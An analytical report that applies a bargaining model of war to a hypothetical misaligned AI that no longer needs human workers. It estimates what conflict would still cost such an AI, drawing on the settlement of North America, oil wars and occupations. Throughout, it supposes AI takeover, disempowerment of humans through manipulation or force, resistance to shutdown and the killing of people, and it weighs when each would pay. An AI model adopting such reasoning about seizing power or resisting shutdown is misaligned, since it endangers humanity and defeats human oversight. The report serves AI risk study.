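# Costs of conflict that remain for an AI that needs no human workers

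## What does it mean for war to be costly to an AI?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry that an AI with its own goals might one day take resources and control from humans by force. A common reassurance is that AI depends on people to mine raw materials, run chip factories and repair power lines, so an AI that went to war with humans would wreck its own workforce. This argument fails if machines learn to do that work. Such an AI might still lose something by fighting, and the size of that loss would determine whether it had any reason to offer humans a deal and how much the deal could give them.

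*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and AI. In the model, humans have leverage from the resources they provide, such as labor and chips, and from the costs they can impose. In this report, *labor dependence* means an AI's need for human work to run, repair and expand what it relies on. *Remaining costs* are the losses it would still suffer from fighting humans after that need has ended.

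### The AI in question

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Reasoning strategically means predicting what others will do and planning accordingly. The AI at issue shares the conflicting goals (it is *misaligned*, in the field's term) and the ability to plan. It need not be conscious or hostile. It competes with humans for resources, and humans have reason to switch off a system that pursues the wrong goals, which would stop it from achieving them.

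The AI considered here can also run and expand its machines without human workers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, proposed a test for this in January 2026. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. To pass, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain power plants and buildings, mine and purify quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and find substitutes when a material ran short.

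No AI today can do without human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about robotics. Lee doubts that robot hands, durability and repair costs will improve quickly, while Cotra thinks the main bottleneck is the robots' "brains". The bargaining analysis does not depend on who is right about the date.

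Self-sufficiency is also different from overwhelming strength, though writers often conflate the two. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems into low, moderate and high power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, while high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. According to the paper, the strongest high-power systems may neither need anything from humans nor face any risk in attacking them. These are separate conditions, since an AI could have no use for human workers and still have a good deal to lose in a war. The case that matters most below is a *dominant AI*, one that would very probably win a war against humanity but might lose something in the process.

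Referring to "the AI" and "humans" treats each side as a single party, and a reader of Goldstein's paper objected that neither is likely to be one. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or several acting collectively, with enough power to compete with human states. That seems adequate for defining the model, but it leaves out rival AIs and divided human governments, which can change what a war costs.

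### The bargaining model of war

Some formal models of human-AI conflict don't include the option of a deal. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Conflict is the only equilibrium once the AI's incentive to confront is zero or higher. Such a game can show when fighting is worthwhile, but it has no option between peace on existing terms and war.

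The standard model of the middle ground comes from a political science paper, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon started from the puzzle of why two sides fight when war is costly and both would have done better to agree on the outcome beforehand. He asked what range of agreements each side would prefer to fighting. His model applies to an AI and humans with little change.

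Let the prize be everything in dispute (land, energy, computing hardware, political control) and set its value at 1. A *settlement* gives the AI a share x and leaves humans with 1 − x. If the two sides fight instead, the AI wins the whole prize with probability p and humans win it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs the AI a and costs humans h, whoever wins. Each side's *war value* is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs:

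- for the AI, p − a;
- for humans, 1 − p − h.

The AI accepts a settlement if its share is worth at least its war value, so it needs x ≥ p − a. Humans accept if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − h, which rearranges to x ≤ p + h. Both conditions hold together when

p − a ≤ x ≤ p + h.

This is the *bargaining range*. Its width is a + h, so some deal exists that both sides prefer to war whenever fighting costs them anything. (A share cannot exceed the whole prize, so if p + h comes to more than 1, the range stops at 1.)

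In Fearon's example, two evenly matched parties are dividing $100. Either can force a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and any split that gives each party between $30 and $70 leaves neither worse off than fighting would.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is one true probability that a given side would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, the prize is divisible. Third, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so neither would prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a sure half of it. Fearon defends the third assumption by pointing out that leaders generally want to keep their territory and power, but this defense is about human leaders and may not apply to an AI. An AI that disliked risk would settle for less than p − a, which helps humans, while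 one that liked risk would hold out for more.

Even when a range of deals is acceptable to the parties, they may not find one or keep it, and poor information or a lack of trust can still lead to war.

Fearon's cost terms, a and h, are relative to what each side stands to gain. If a war burns out the AI's data centers, a is large if the AI is fighting over one province, but very small if victory would bring it the whole planet and whatever lies beyond. Estimating a therefore requires knowing what the AI stands to gain as well as how much equipment the war would destroy.

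### The cap on the human share

The most that humans can hold in any settlement is whatever remains after the AI takes the least it would accept. That is 1 − (p − a), or

(1 − p) + a.

The first term is the humans' chance of winning, and the second is the AI's cost of fighting. As p approaches 1, the first term vanishes and only a remains. Humans facing an AI that is nearly certain to win can therefore secure a share no larger than the AI's cost of fighting.

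Take a prize of 100, with p = 0.95, a = 10 and h = 3. War is worth 95 − 10 = 85 to the AI and 5 − 3 = 2 to humans. The AI's share in a settlement lies between 85 and 98, and humans get at most 15. Ten of those 15 points come from the AI's costs and five from the chance that humans would win. Changing one or two numbers at a time shows what moves the cap:

| Case (prize of 100) | p | a | h | AI's share | Most humans can hold |
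|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.95 | 10 | 3 | 85 to 98 | 15 |
| War hurts humans more | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 85 to 100 | 15 |
| War hurts the AI more | 0.95 | 20 | 3 | 75 to 98 | 25 |
| AI is stronger | 0.99 | 10 | 3 | 89 to 100 | 11 |
| AI is stronger and fights cheaply | 0.99 | 1 | 3 | 98 to 100 | 2 |

The formula for the cap does not include humans' losses from war, h. A larger h widens the bargaining range, but only by adding deals that are worse for humans, because humans will accept less to avoid a war that would hurt them more.

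Where a settlement falls beneath the cap depends on who makes the offers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides on the model, works through a derivation in which one side makes a demand that the other can only accept or reject. The best demand leaves the other side with exactly its war value. Humans in the example end up with 2 if the AI makes the demand, but they can concede 85 and keep 15 if they make the final offer. When h is greater than 1 − p, humans would lose more by fighting than by handing over everything, so an AI that makes the final demand can ask for the whole prize.

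An AI can also prefer a costly war to the existing division. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. Suppose the AI in the example currently controls 20 of the 100 points. War is worth 85 to it, so it is dissatisfied, and its costs would have to rise from 10 to 75 for it to stop preferring war. Costs of 10 only leave room for a new division in which humans keep up to 15 of their current 80 points.

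Powell writes the cost of war differently, as a fraction d of the prize that fighting destroys, and Goldstein uses the same version. The AI's war value becomes p(1 − d) and the humans' becomes (1 − p)(1 − d), so the AI's share in a settlement runs

from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Goldstein's text loosely gives the upper bound as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the value of war to the humans, not the most they would let the AI have. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.1, this is 4.5 out of 100, far below the AI's minimum of 85.5. The correct upper bound is 100 minus 4.5, or 95.5. Because the AI's minimum is 85.5, humans can hold at most 14.5, close to the figure in the first example.

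A side that expects to win a war also expects to own what is left afterward, which is not obvious from the symbols a and h. If a war destroys power stations that now belong to humans, a dominant AI bears nearly all of that loss, because it would otherwise have taken them intact. In this version of the formula, the human share can reach (1 − p) + pd, which approaches d as p approaches 1. So damage to human property can raise the cap, as long as the AI wants the property. Human deaths and suffering raise it only if the AI places some value on the people.

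Goldstein also warns that the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and compares the extreme case to people stepping on ant-hills. If he is right, *a* falls while *p* rises, so both parts of the cap shrink. A dominant AI would then have little to lose, and humans would have little to bargain with. How far *a* falls is an empirical question, and the answer differs by kind of cost.

### The remaining costs

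Salib and Goldstein name three ways in which an attack consumes value: spending on weapons, collateral damage to the resources that the attacker hopes to seize, and the risk of a counterattack. For an AI without labor dependence, a fuller list has five entries:

- Fighting could destroy equipment and data that the AI wants to keep.
- Humans might defeat the AI, or sabotage it badly while losing.
- Rival AIs or allies of humanity might punish the attacker, or exploit it while the war has weakened it.
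- Agents that learn of the attack might trust the AI less in later bargaining and offer it worse terms.
- Killing humans would be irreversible, and the AI might later find that it had a use for them. The worth of keeping such a choice open is its *option value*.

These costs enter the model in different places. The chance of outright defeat is already included as 1 − p, so adding it to a would count it twice. Sabotage by a losing side belongs in a. A third party (any agent besides the attacker and its target) can lower p by joining the war or raise a by imposing penalties after it.

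### Attacking, seizing control and killing

Salib and Goldstein define an AI "attack" broadly, as any strategy an AI might use to prevent humans from pursuing their goals. The definition suits their game, in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. But it covers three acts that can occur separately, so it is too coarse for judging what the remaining costs might deter.

*Attacking* means starting a fight, which the AI may lose. *Seizing control* means causing human *disempowerment*, a permanent loss of human control over resources and decisions. An AI might do that through a war, or with little open fighting, by manipulating people and gradually accumulating power. *Killing* may happen during either act, long afterwards, or not at all.

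Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and hold it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. At that stage, they could not kill everyone without also destroying themselves. Self-sufficiency therefore removes a barrier to extermination that may never have applied to takeover.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes seizing power from killing people. It defines takeover as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely honor. Deaths could come about in three ways: killing people could make the takeover easier or more secure, rapid industrial growth could destroy the conditions that people need to live, or the AIs could actively want humans dead, which the paper considers unlikely. The overall guess is that a takeover would kill about half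 of all living people in expectation and carry about a 25% chance of extinction, with industrial growth accounting for most of the extinction risk. The paper is described in its own text as low-effort and very speculative, so the numbers deserve little weight, but the distinction between losing power and dying doesn't depend on them.

Each remaining cost discourages some of these acts more than others. Wrecked equipment and the risk of defeat are reasons not to attack, though an AI that could gain control quietly would avoid much of both. Option value is mainly a reason not to kill people, since an AI can disempower them and still keep them alive. The risk of defeat is a reason not to start a war, but once fighting has started, it becomes a reason to make sure that humans cannot regroup and strike again. According to the Redwood notes, a weaker AI is likely to kill a larger fraction of people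 for that reason.

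## Which costs of conquest disappear when human labor is worthless?

A conqueror usually wants what a country produces. In today's economies, most of the value of output goes to human work, and a smaller part goes to natural resources and physical capital such as machines and buildings. An attacker that kills the inhabitants or drives them out therefore destroys most of what it wanted. Capturing the workers alive is not much better, because they flee, hide what they make, work slowly and break equipment, and the conqueror has to pay for guards. Buying what they produce is usually cheaper than taking it by force.

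In the bargaining model, labor increases the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. Suppose human work accounts for 60 points of a prize of 100 and property for the other 40, and the winner of a war would lose half the value of the work and a tenth of the property. Fighting then destroys 34 points, and humans facing an AI with a 95% chance of winning can hold up to about 37. If human work is worth nothing and all 100 points are property, the same war destroys only 10 points, and humans can hold at most 14.5.

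Salib and Goldstein collect evidence that trade between groups discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. But all of this evidence comes from a world where human work was valuable, so it is a weak guide to how a party would treat people whose work it did not need.

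### How far AI still depends on workers

AIs still depend almost completely on human labor. In 2026, Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, set out a scale for measuring this dependence. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce anything at all in it without humans, "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. By Cotra's account, no major sector had clearly reached even adequacy, and farm machines such as combine harvesters still needed people to run them.

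AI research was the closest to adequacy. Cotra thought that AI agents doing it alone would probably get stuck within weeks, though she would not have been very surprised to learn that they were already adequate. She expected the physical supply chain that makes and powers AI chips to reach adequacy later.

That chain is currently short of workers. *Jensen Huang tells electricians and plumbers this is your time* (Bove, 2026) reports a speech in which the head of the chip company Nvidia described the demand for electricians, plumbers and iron workers to build AI infrastructure. The chief executive of Saint-Gobain, a construction supplier, named labor as one of the industry's main bottlenecks (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*). Robots are still far behind people at installing wiring, welding pipes and similar work in changing surroundings (CTech, 2026).

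Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In his debate with Cotra, Lee argued that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems might recover it by trial and error.

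An AI could also come to depend on only a small part of the population before it stops needing human workers entirely. Cotra and Lee discussed an economy in which an AI makes all the decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this might be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, and guessed that it would take tens of millions of workers, about 1% of humanity or less. The AI would then have reason to keep those workers alive, along with the people who feed and care for them, but its need for labor would not protect everyone else.

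### Property without people

If AI can do every job, an hour of human work is worth no more than the cost of running an AI that does the same thing. People would then get nearly all their income from what they own, such as land, mines, power stations and computing hardware. Property is much easier to steal than labor, because workers can strike. A conqueror who seizes a mine needs nobody's cooperation to work it if machines can do the digging.

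The conqueror also no longer loses a trading partner. It can replace the inhabitants with more copies of its own AIs and trade with those copies instead. It now owns everything it used to buy from the previous owners. A human government with enough AI workers would likewise have less reason to leave a weak neighbor alone. The closest precedents are conquests in which the attackers wanted land more than subjects.

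The costs of conquest that disappear when an AI no longer depends on human labor are losing the workforce, having to guard it, and giving up future trade in its services. Some economists and legal scholars think the AI would still have economic reasons to spare people.

### A ruler who taxes

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI too strong for humans to punish may leave them enough to live on. In one version of his model, humans can flee to rival AIs. In another, they cannot flee, but the AI restrains itself because it has an interest in what they will produce later. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in its subjects' output has reason not to ruin them.

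The AI in the model wants zinc, and humans make it. In each period the AI can trade, tax or steal. It never trades, because it can get the zinc without paying. The choice is between taking everything at once and taking a regular share that leaves people with enough to go on producing. Four quantities decide it:

- S is what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything.
- s is what it gets in each later period after doing so, when people have little reason to produce.
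- T is the tax it could collect in every period instead.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next period. A more patient AI has a higher δ.

Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the condition becomes 95δ ≥ 80, so the AI taxes if δ is at least about 0.84. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and plundering 145, but at δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and plundering 120.

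Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But the required patience rises steeply when human output loses its value. If T falls to 0.1 and s to 0, while S stays at 100 because the land and machines are still worth taking, the AI taxes only if δ is at least 0.999. If people produce nothing of use whether or not the AI plunders them, T equals s, and no δ below 1 is high enough.

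Even an AI that expected to live a long time might not have a δ that close to 1, because if it could invest what it seized, it would lose returns by waiting. If its capital grows at a yearly rate g, a unit received next year is worth at most 1/(1 + g) today. With periods of one year, plunder becomes the better choice when growth exceeds about 19% in the example where labor is valuable, or about 0.1% when labor is nearly worthless. An AI that was rapidly building factories and power plants would easily exceed 0.1% and might exceed 19%.

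Even when taxation is the AI's best option, humans have lost control. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed and educate slaves and give them medical care if that raised their output. So the model describes how a dominant AI would treat people after they are disempowered, and includes no reason for the AI to avoid disempowering them.

### Refusing to produce

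Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from humans and therefore no stake in their future. He adapts a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first and produce either a surplus for trade or only enough for themselves. The AI would take any surplus, so humans produce only what they need.

The AI can then steal the little that exists, ignore the humans, or pay in advance for goods that they will make later. Call the value of those goods E, the value of ignoring humans and using the effort elsewhere I, and the discount on later delivery β. The AI pays in advance when βE is at least I, or

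β ≥ I/E.

If I = 4 and E = 5, it is worthwhile whenever β is at least 0.8. Humans are better off in this case than under the taxing ruler because they are paid for their work. They can bargain because the AI cannot steal goods nobody has made yet.

Thompson assumes that E is greater than I, so humans can make something worth more to the AI than the best alternative use of its effort. An AI that can make the same goods at least as cheaply has no such reason to buy them, and if E is no greater than I, no β below 1 satisfies the condition. Threatening to stop work protects only future output, because humans cannot withhold land, ore or a finished power station by refusing to work. Growing only enough food to live on does not remove the AI's reason to conquer people if it wants their fields.

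In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but its other activities might harm people as a side effect, such as through pollution. Humans might then bribe it to cause less harm, if the terms were not too difficult to agree on and enforce. The greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay.

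An AI that needs no human workers can still want more energy, metal and land, which humans own. If it wants nothing that humans have, they cannot bribe it. A bribe could work if the AI wants some human property but seizing it would have higher costs than accepting it as payment. The bribe then depends on those costs and does not require human labor.

### Many small deals

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. No court could enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because after a breach there might be no court left. But a court can enforce a trade of computing time for a vaccine. Both parties survive such a trade and can make another, whereas an attack happens only once.

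In one illustration, attacking a side that does not fight back is worth 5,000, and each exchange is worth 3 to each party. After 1,667 exchanges, each party has earned 5,001 from trade, so peace is the better choice.

The calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. This is true only for very patient traders. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Below that level, no number of exchanges is enough. Frequent trade helps, because an AI would hardly discount between two deals an hour apart. The result then depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with the prize, and a year of trade is worth less as the value of human labor falls. If each exchange were worth 0.003 instead of 3, keeping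 the peace would take almost 1.7 million exchanges even without discounting.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labor becomes worthless. Trade in resources alone could make peace worthwhile, because war would destroy things the parties could otherwise exchange, but only until the resources had changed hands. Their result also requires that the parties not know in advance when trading will stop, and both can foresee when a fixed stock of land or metal will run out. With their numbers, attacking is worth more than finishing the trade once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remain, so a party that expects this has reason to attack even earlier.

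### Comparative advantage

One argument is that human labor may keep its value for a long time, even if AI becomes better at everything. It relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that a party should leave a task to others when its own time or equipment is worth more elsewhere. For example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

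An AI that wants only to find prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers, because any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. This reasoning holds however capable the AI becomes. Thompson uses the same reasoning to explain why an AI that makes zinc better than humans would still have human output to tax.

But an AI can copy itself, so unlike Alice, it would rarely be short of time. Salib and Goldstein expect chips or energy to be the limit. If the AI is short of chips, hiring humans makes sense, since people do not need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, humans use energy too, and an AI that could do their work with less of it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

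Even when human work saves the AI something, comparative advantage shows only that trading with humans is better than having no dealings with them. It doesn't compare trading with taking what they own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) make this objection in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to earlier writers who expected gains from trade to keep powerful AI cooperative. In the paper's model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force.

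Suppose a worker's repairs save an AI 2 units of energy a year after wages, and the land that houses and feeds the worker would yield 10 units a year under solar panels. Compared with ignoring the worker, the AI gains 2 units a year by trading and 10 by taking the land. Trade is therefore better for the AI only if seizing and holding the land takes more than 8 units a year.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their model with a universe of regions made up of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to change a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about the region where humans live, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, then under every optimal strategy it burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

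Nobody in this example fights back, so it shows what an indifferent agent does when resources are easy to take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would leave a region alone if stripping it would use more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible for Earth, where each square meter of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. But they do not estimate what the agent would use up or lose in a war, and the size of the gain alone cannot show whether conquest would be worthwhile.

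### Paying people to stay out of the way

People with no useful labor to offer can still offer not to get in the way. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) responds to the common argument that a powerful AI would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. Grace argues that ants could do plenty of useful work. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. People don't hire them because humans and ants cannot communicate.

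Grace adds that trade would be worthwhile even if the ants did no work. If people could offer the ants in a house a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving, the ants would get the honey and live, and the people would save the trouble of killing them. An AI could make such an offer to humans. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans, but that does not rule out this kind of deal.

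An AI would pay people no more to leave a piece of land than it would cost to remove them by force. The least they would accept depends on what they would lose by leaving and what they expect to happen if they refuse. If the cost of removal fell from 10 units to 2, the most the AI would pay would also fall from 10 to 2, however much the people would lose. Unlike the ants, which have a garden to go to, people might have nowhere to live if an AI wanted the whole planet, and a payment would be of little use to them unless it included a place to live. The AI would also have to expect people to keep the agreement, and their promise to stay away would be worth less to it if even a small minority came back to sabotage its machines.

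## What did past conquests cost when the prize was land or resources?

Every conqueror in history has depended on human labor, but some wanted land or minerals far more than they wanted subjects. Their wars are the closest evidence of what conquest costs when labor is not the prize. These costs are easier to interpret when compared with those of occupiers who wanted factories and the people who worked in them.

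### Occupied industrial societies

Liberman (1993), in *The Spoils of Conquest*, argued that ruthless invaders can profit from conquering a modern industrial country by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. Many political scientists had assumed that popular resistance and the cost of policing such a country would use up the gains.

In his 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?*, Peter Liberman examined whether conquest paid in five occupations: Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg (1914–1918), France in the Ruhr and Rhineland (1923–1924), the Japanese empire (1910–1945), Nazi Germany in Western Europe (1940–1944) and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe (1945–1989). He considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered economy is worth half as much to its occupier as a committed ally's economy. Occupation paid badly in Belgium and at first in the Ruhr, which he blamed on the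 occupiers not being ruthless enough.

Liberman thought repression could take few resources because people in advanced economies are easy to coerce. Few of them grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving, and modern transport and surveillance help it find and punish resisters. He pointed out that the Soviet army had to intervene on a large scale in Eastern Europe only three times.

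Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objected that the sample includes only countries that invaders had already subdued. A population that gives in easily to an invasion will probably give in easily to an occupation, so France in 1940 is weak evidence of what the Nazis would have faced in Britain. Brooks also doubted that the Soviet empire was profitable. He cited an estimate that it cost up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64% of that going to Eastern Europe, and a 1988 report that put the yearly subsidy to East European allies at $17 billion. The small number of interventions might only mean that the Soviet garrisons were large.

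Liberman left the costs of fighting, sanctions and retaliation by other states out of his accounts. He agreed that conquest is usually unprofitable once they are included. These costs would also remain for an AI that needs no human workers. The costs he and Brooks argued about, such as strikes, shirking and the guards needed to prevent them, come mostly from needing the inhabitants to work. Sabotage is an exception, because people the occupier has no wish to employ can still cut its power lines.

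### Economies spread across borders

Brooks also argued that an advanced country would be less profitable to conquer than it used to be, even if nobody resisted. Much of its wealth is the knowledge of skilled people, some of whom would flee. An occupier cannot easily tell whether an engineer is thinking or shirking, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation. Captured machines may also be of little use without the workers trained to run them. These losses all arise because the conqueror needs people, so an AI that could design and run the machines itself would avoid them.

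His argument about geography does not depend on who does the work. A car's engine may come from one country, its body panels from a second and its transmission from a third. An invader that captures only the transmission plant has to build factories for the other parts, convert existing factories to make them, or buy them. It could try to sell the transmissions, but the buyers would look for a safer supplier. An AI that seized one region would have the same trouble with chips or solar panels. If it seized the whole planet, it would own every stage of production, though a war on that scale might wreck some of them.

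Brooks also expected investors to avoid conquered territory, because an invader cannot credibly promise not to confiscate their money. This would matter to an AI only if it needed outside capital.

Finally, states have less reason to conquer what their companies can buy. In 1989, subsidiaries of American firms made up a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks gave this as one reason the United States had no wish to conquer Canada. Owning property could also reduce what an AI would gain from conquest, if the law allowed it to own property and it expected humans to respect its ownership.

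These arguments are deductions. Brooks acknowledged that there had been too few conquests of advanced countries since 1945 to test them properly.

### Settlers and Native Americans

The settlement of North America is a closer precedent, because most of the disputes were over land. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) modeled each dispute as a choice between fighting and negotiating, based on their relative costs, and compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades.

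The explanation in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* centers on who paid for the fighting. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who tried to take Indian land by force generally fought on their own or with the help of a local militia. The United States then established a standing army, which made war cheaper for the people who would get the land. Unclear land rights also made negotiation more expensive, according to the article.

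The bargaining model shows how these changes could work together. Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to settlers, who would win a war for it with probability 0.8 and lose 30 in the fighting. Their expected gain from war is 50, so they would pay up to 50 to buy the land instead of fighting. If an army raises their chance of winning to 0.95 and cuts their losses to 5, their expected gain from war rises to 90 and they will pay at most 10. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) found this kind of effect in the treaties, where the US government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid for Indian land.

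A lower price does not by itself lead to war, because both sides still prefer some deal to fighting. But once war is worth 90 to the settlers, even getting the whole tract free by treaty would gain them only 10 more than war. If negotiating costs them 15, they will fight.

The dates do not fit the army explanation very well. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, puts the end of the mainly peaceful period at about 1830, more than a decade before the Mexican War. The settlers' numbers, weapons and transport were also changing, and counts of treaties and battles cannot separate these causes.

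A treaty could also be coerced. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion and Activism* (2020) describes relations between the US government and Indigenous peoples as mostly coercive, even without open war. *Annexation or Conquest?*, an economic theory of how empires expand, distinguishes annexation under threat from voluntary annexation and attempted conquest. According to the Independent Institute, payments for Indian lands had reached some $800 million by the twentieth century. The tribes still lost most of their land. The cost of fighting them seems to have affected how much they were paid for it more than whether they kept it.

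Some of the early restraint came from needing Indian partners for the profitable fur trade, but the cost of fighting did not depend on that need. Distant taxpayers paid for the settlers' fighting, whereas an AI that commanded its own machines would have to pay for its own. Better weapons would still make fighting cheaper.

### Oil

States have rarely fought for oil, even though an oil field employs few people relative to its value and an invader would therefore have little need of the local workforce. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, looked at 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territories that contained, or were believed to contain, oil or gas. Countries clashed to get oil about 20 times, and most of these clashes were brief and killed nobody. She found no major war that a state had started mainly for oil.

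Some states seized oil in wars that had other causes. Germany invaded the Russian Caucasus and Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies during the Second World War because they were running short of fuel. Meierding attributes Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States was trying to overthrow him by driving down the price of oil. Controlling Kuwait would have let him raise the price again. Iraq clearly wanted Kuwait's oil, whatever its deeper motive, so her conclusion depends partly on how she classifies motives.

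In a 2016 article for Good Authority, a political science site, Meierding lists four kinds of cost that discourage oil wars. Some of these costs depend more than others on the conqueror needing people.

Invasion damages wells, pipelines and refineries. The Iraqi army set fire to hundreds of oil wells as it retreated from Kuwait (Zborowski 2014, *Target*). An attacker with robot workers would face the same kind of damage.

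During an *occupation*, local people can sabotage whatever survived the invasion. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, insurgents attacked pipelines to cripple oil production and turn the public against the occupation, according to Brookings' *Iraq's Oil Sector One Year After Liberation*. Sabotage would also hurt an occupier that needed no local workers, but such an occupier could prevent it by driving the inhabitants out or killing them. The threat of sabotage might therefore discourage an AI from invading but, if it invaded anyway, make it more dangerous to the people who lived there.

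*International* costs include sanctions and military intervention. Iraq faced both after it seized Kuwait. A conqueror that needs no workers can still face these costs, but only if a third party is strong enough to impose them.

*Investment* costs arise because foreign companies are reluctant to bring money and expertise to conquered oil fields. An AI that could drill and refine by itself would mostly avoid these costs because it wouldn't need other people's skill and capital.

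Three of the four would therefore remain in some form. It is less clear how much they explain, because most states have been able to get oil more easily by buying it. Meierding makes this point herself in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the last chapter of her book. She also notes that gold, spices, salt and iron did inspire imperial conquest between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. By 1912, when oil had become valuable enough to fight over, nationalism was stronger and norms against conquest were emerging.

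The Ford administration considered seizing Middle Eastern oil in 1975, after prices had jumped, but decided that it would cost too much. Germany and Japan did try to seize oil in 1941, because their leaders expected to lose everything without more fuel. The costs of conquest seem to have deterred governments that could manage without conquest, but not those that thought their survival was at stake. An AI that could buy land and energy from humans would be in the position of an ordinary oil importer, but if it expected humans to shut it down, it would be closer to Japan in 1941, and the costs might not deter it.

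### What the attacker could have built instead

The option of buying resources does not explain why powerful countries stopped conquering weak ones whose wealth would be easy to extract. *Crude Calculations* (2021) offers an explanation based on *opportunity cost*, the value of what an attacker could have done with the same resources. A rich country gives up more than a poor one when it diverts productive assets to conquest, because its assets would have earned more at home.

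A war that ties up machines for a year loses the output they would have produced, even if none are damaged. If that output is 5 units, a prize worth 30 could still be worth taking, but not if it is 50. But higher productivity can also make conquest more attractive, since a more productive attacker can usually build better weapons and get more out of what it captures.

None of this depends on human labor. A robot fighting a war cannot build a solar farm, just as a conscript cannot work in a factory. Fast growth makes an AI more inclined to plunder people than to tax them, but it also means the AI would lose more if a war interrupted that growth.

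How much an AI gives up by going to war depends on what limits its growth. If it has plenty of free land and energy but too few machines, every machine it sends to war is a serious loss. If it has more machines than places to put them, it can send the idle ones and lose little, and human land would give it the space it lacks. The AI would therefore give up less by going to war as it ran out of room to expand peacefully.

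### Voters, soldiers and copies

Human conquerors had to keep other humans on their side. Brooks lists the public's growing resistance to war among the costs that have risen for advanced states since 1945. An AI has no voters to answer to and no soldiers who can die. When a robot is destroyed in battle, the AI loses only equipment if copies of the robot's software exist elsewhere. Estimates based on human wars will therefore tend to exaggerate what an AI would lose.

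Copying would also make it easier to hold territory. Past empires had to find, pay and supervise many officials and troops, and could not always trust them. An AI could make as many copies of a reliable administrator as its hardware could run.

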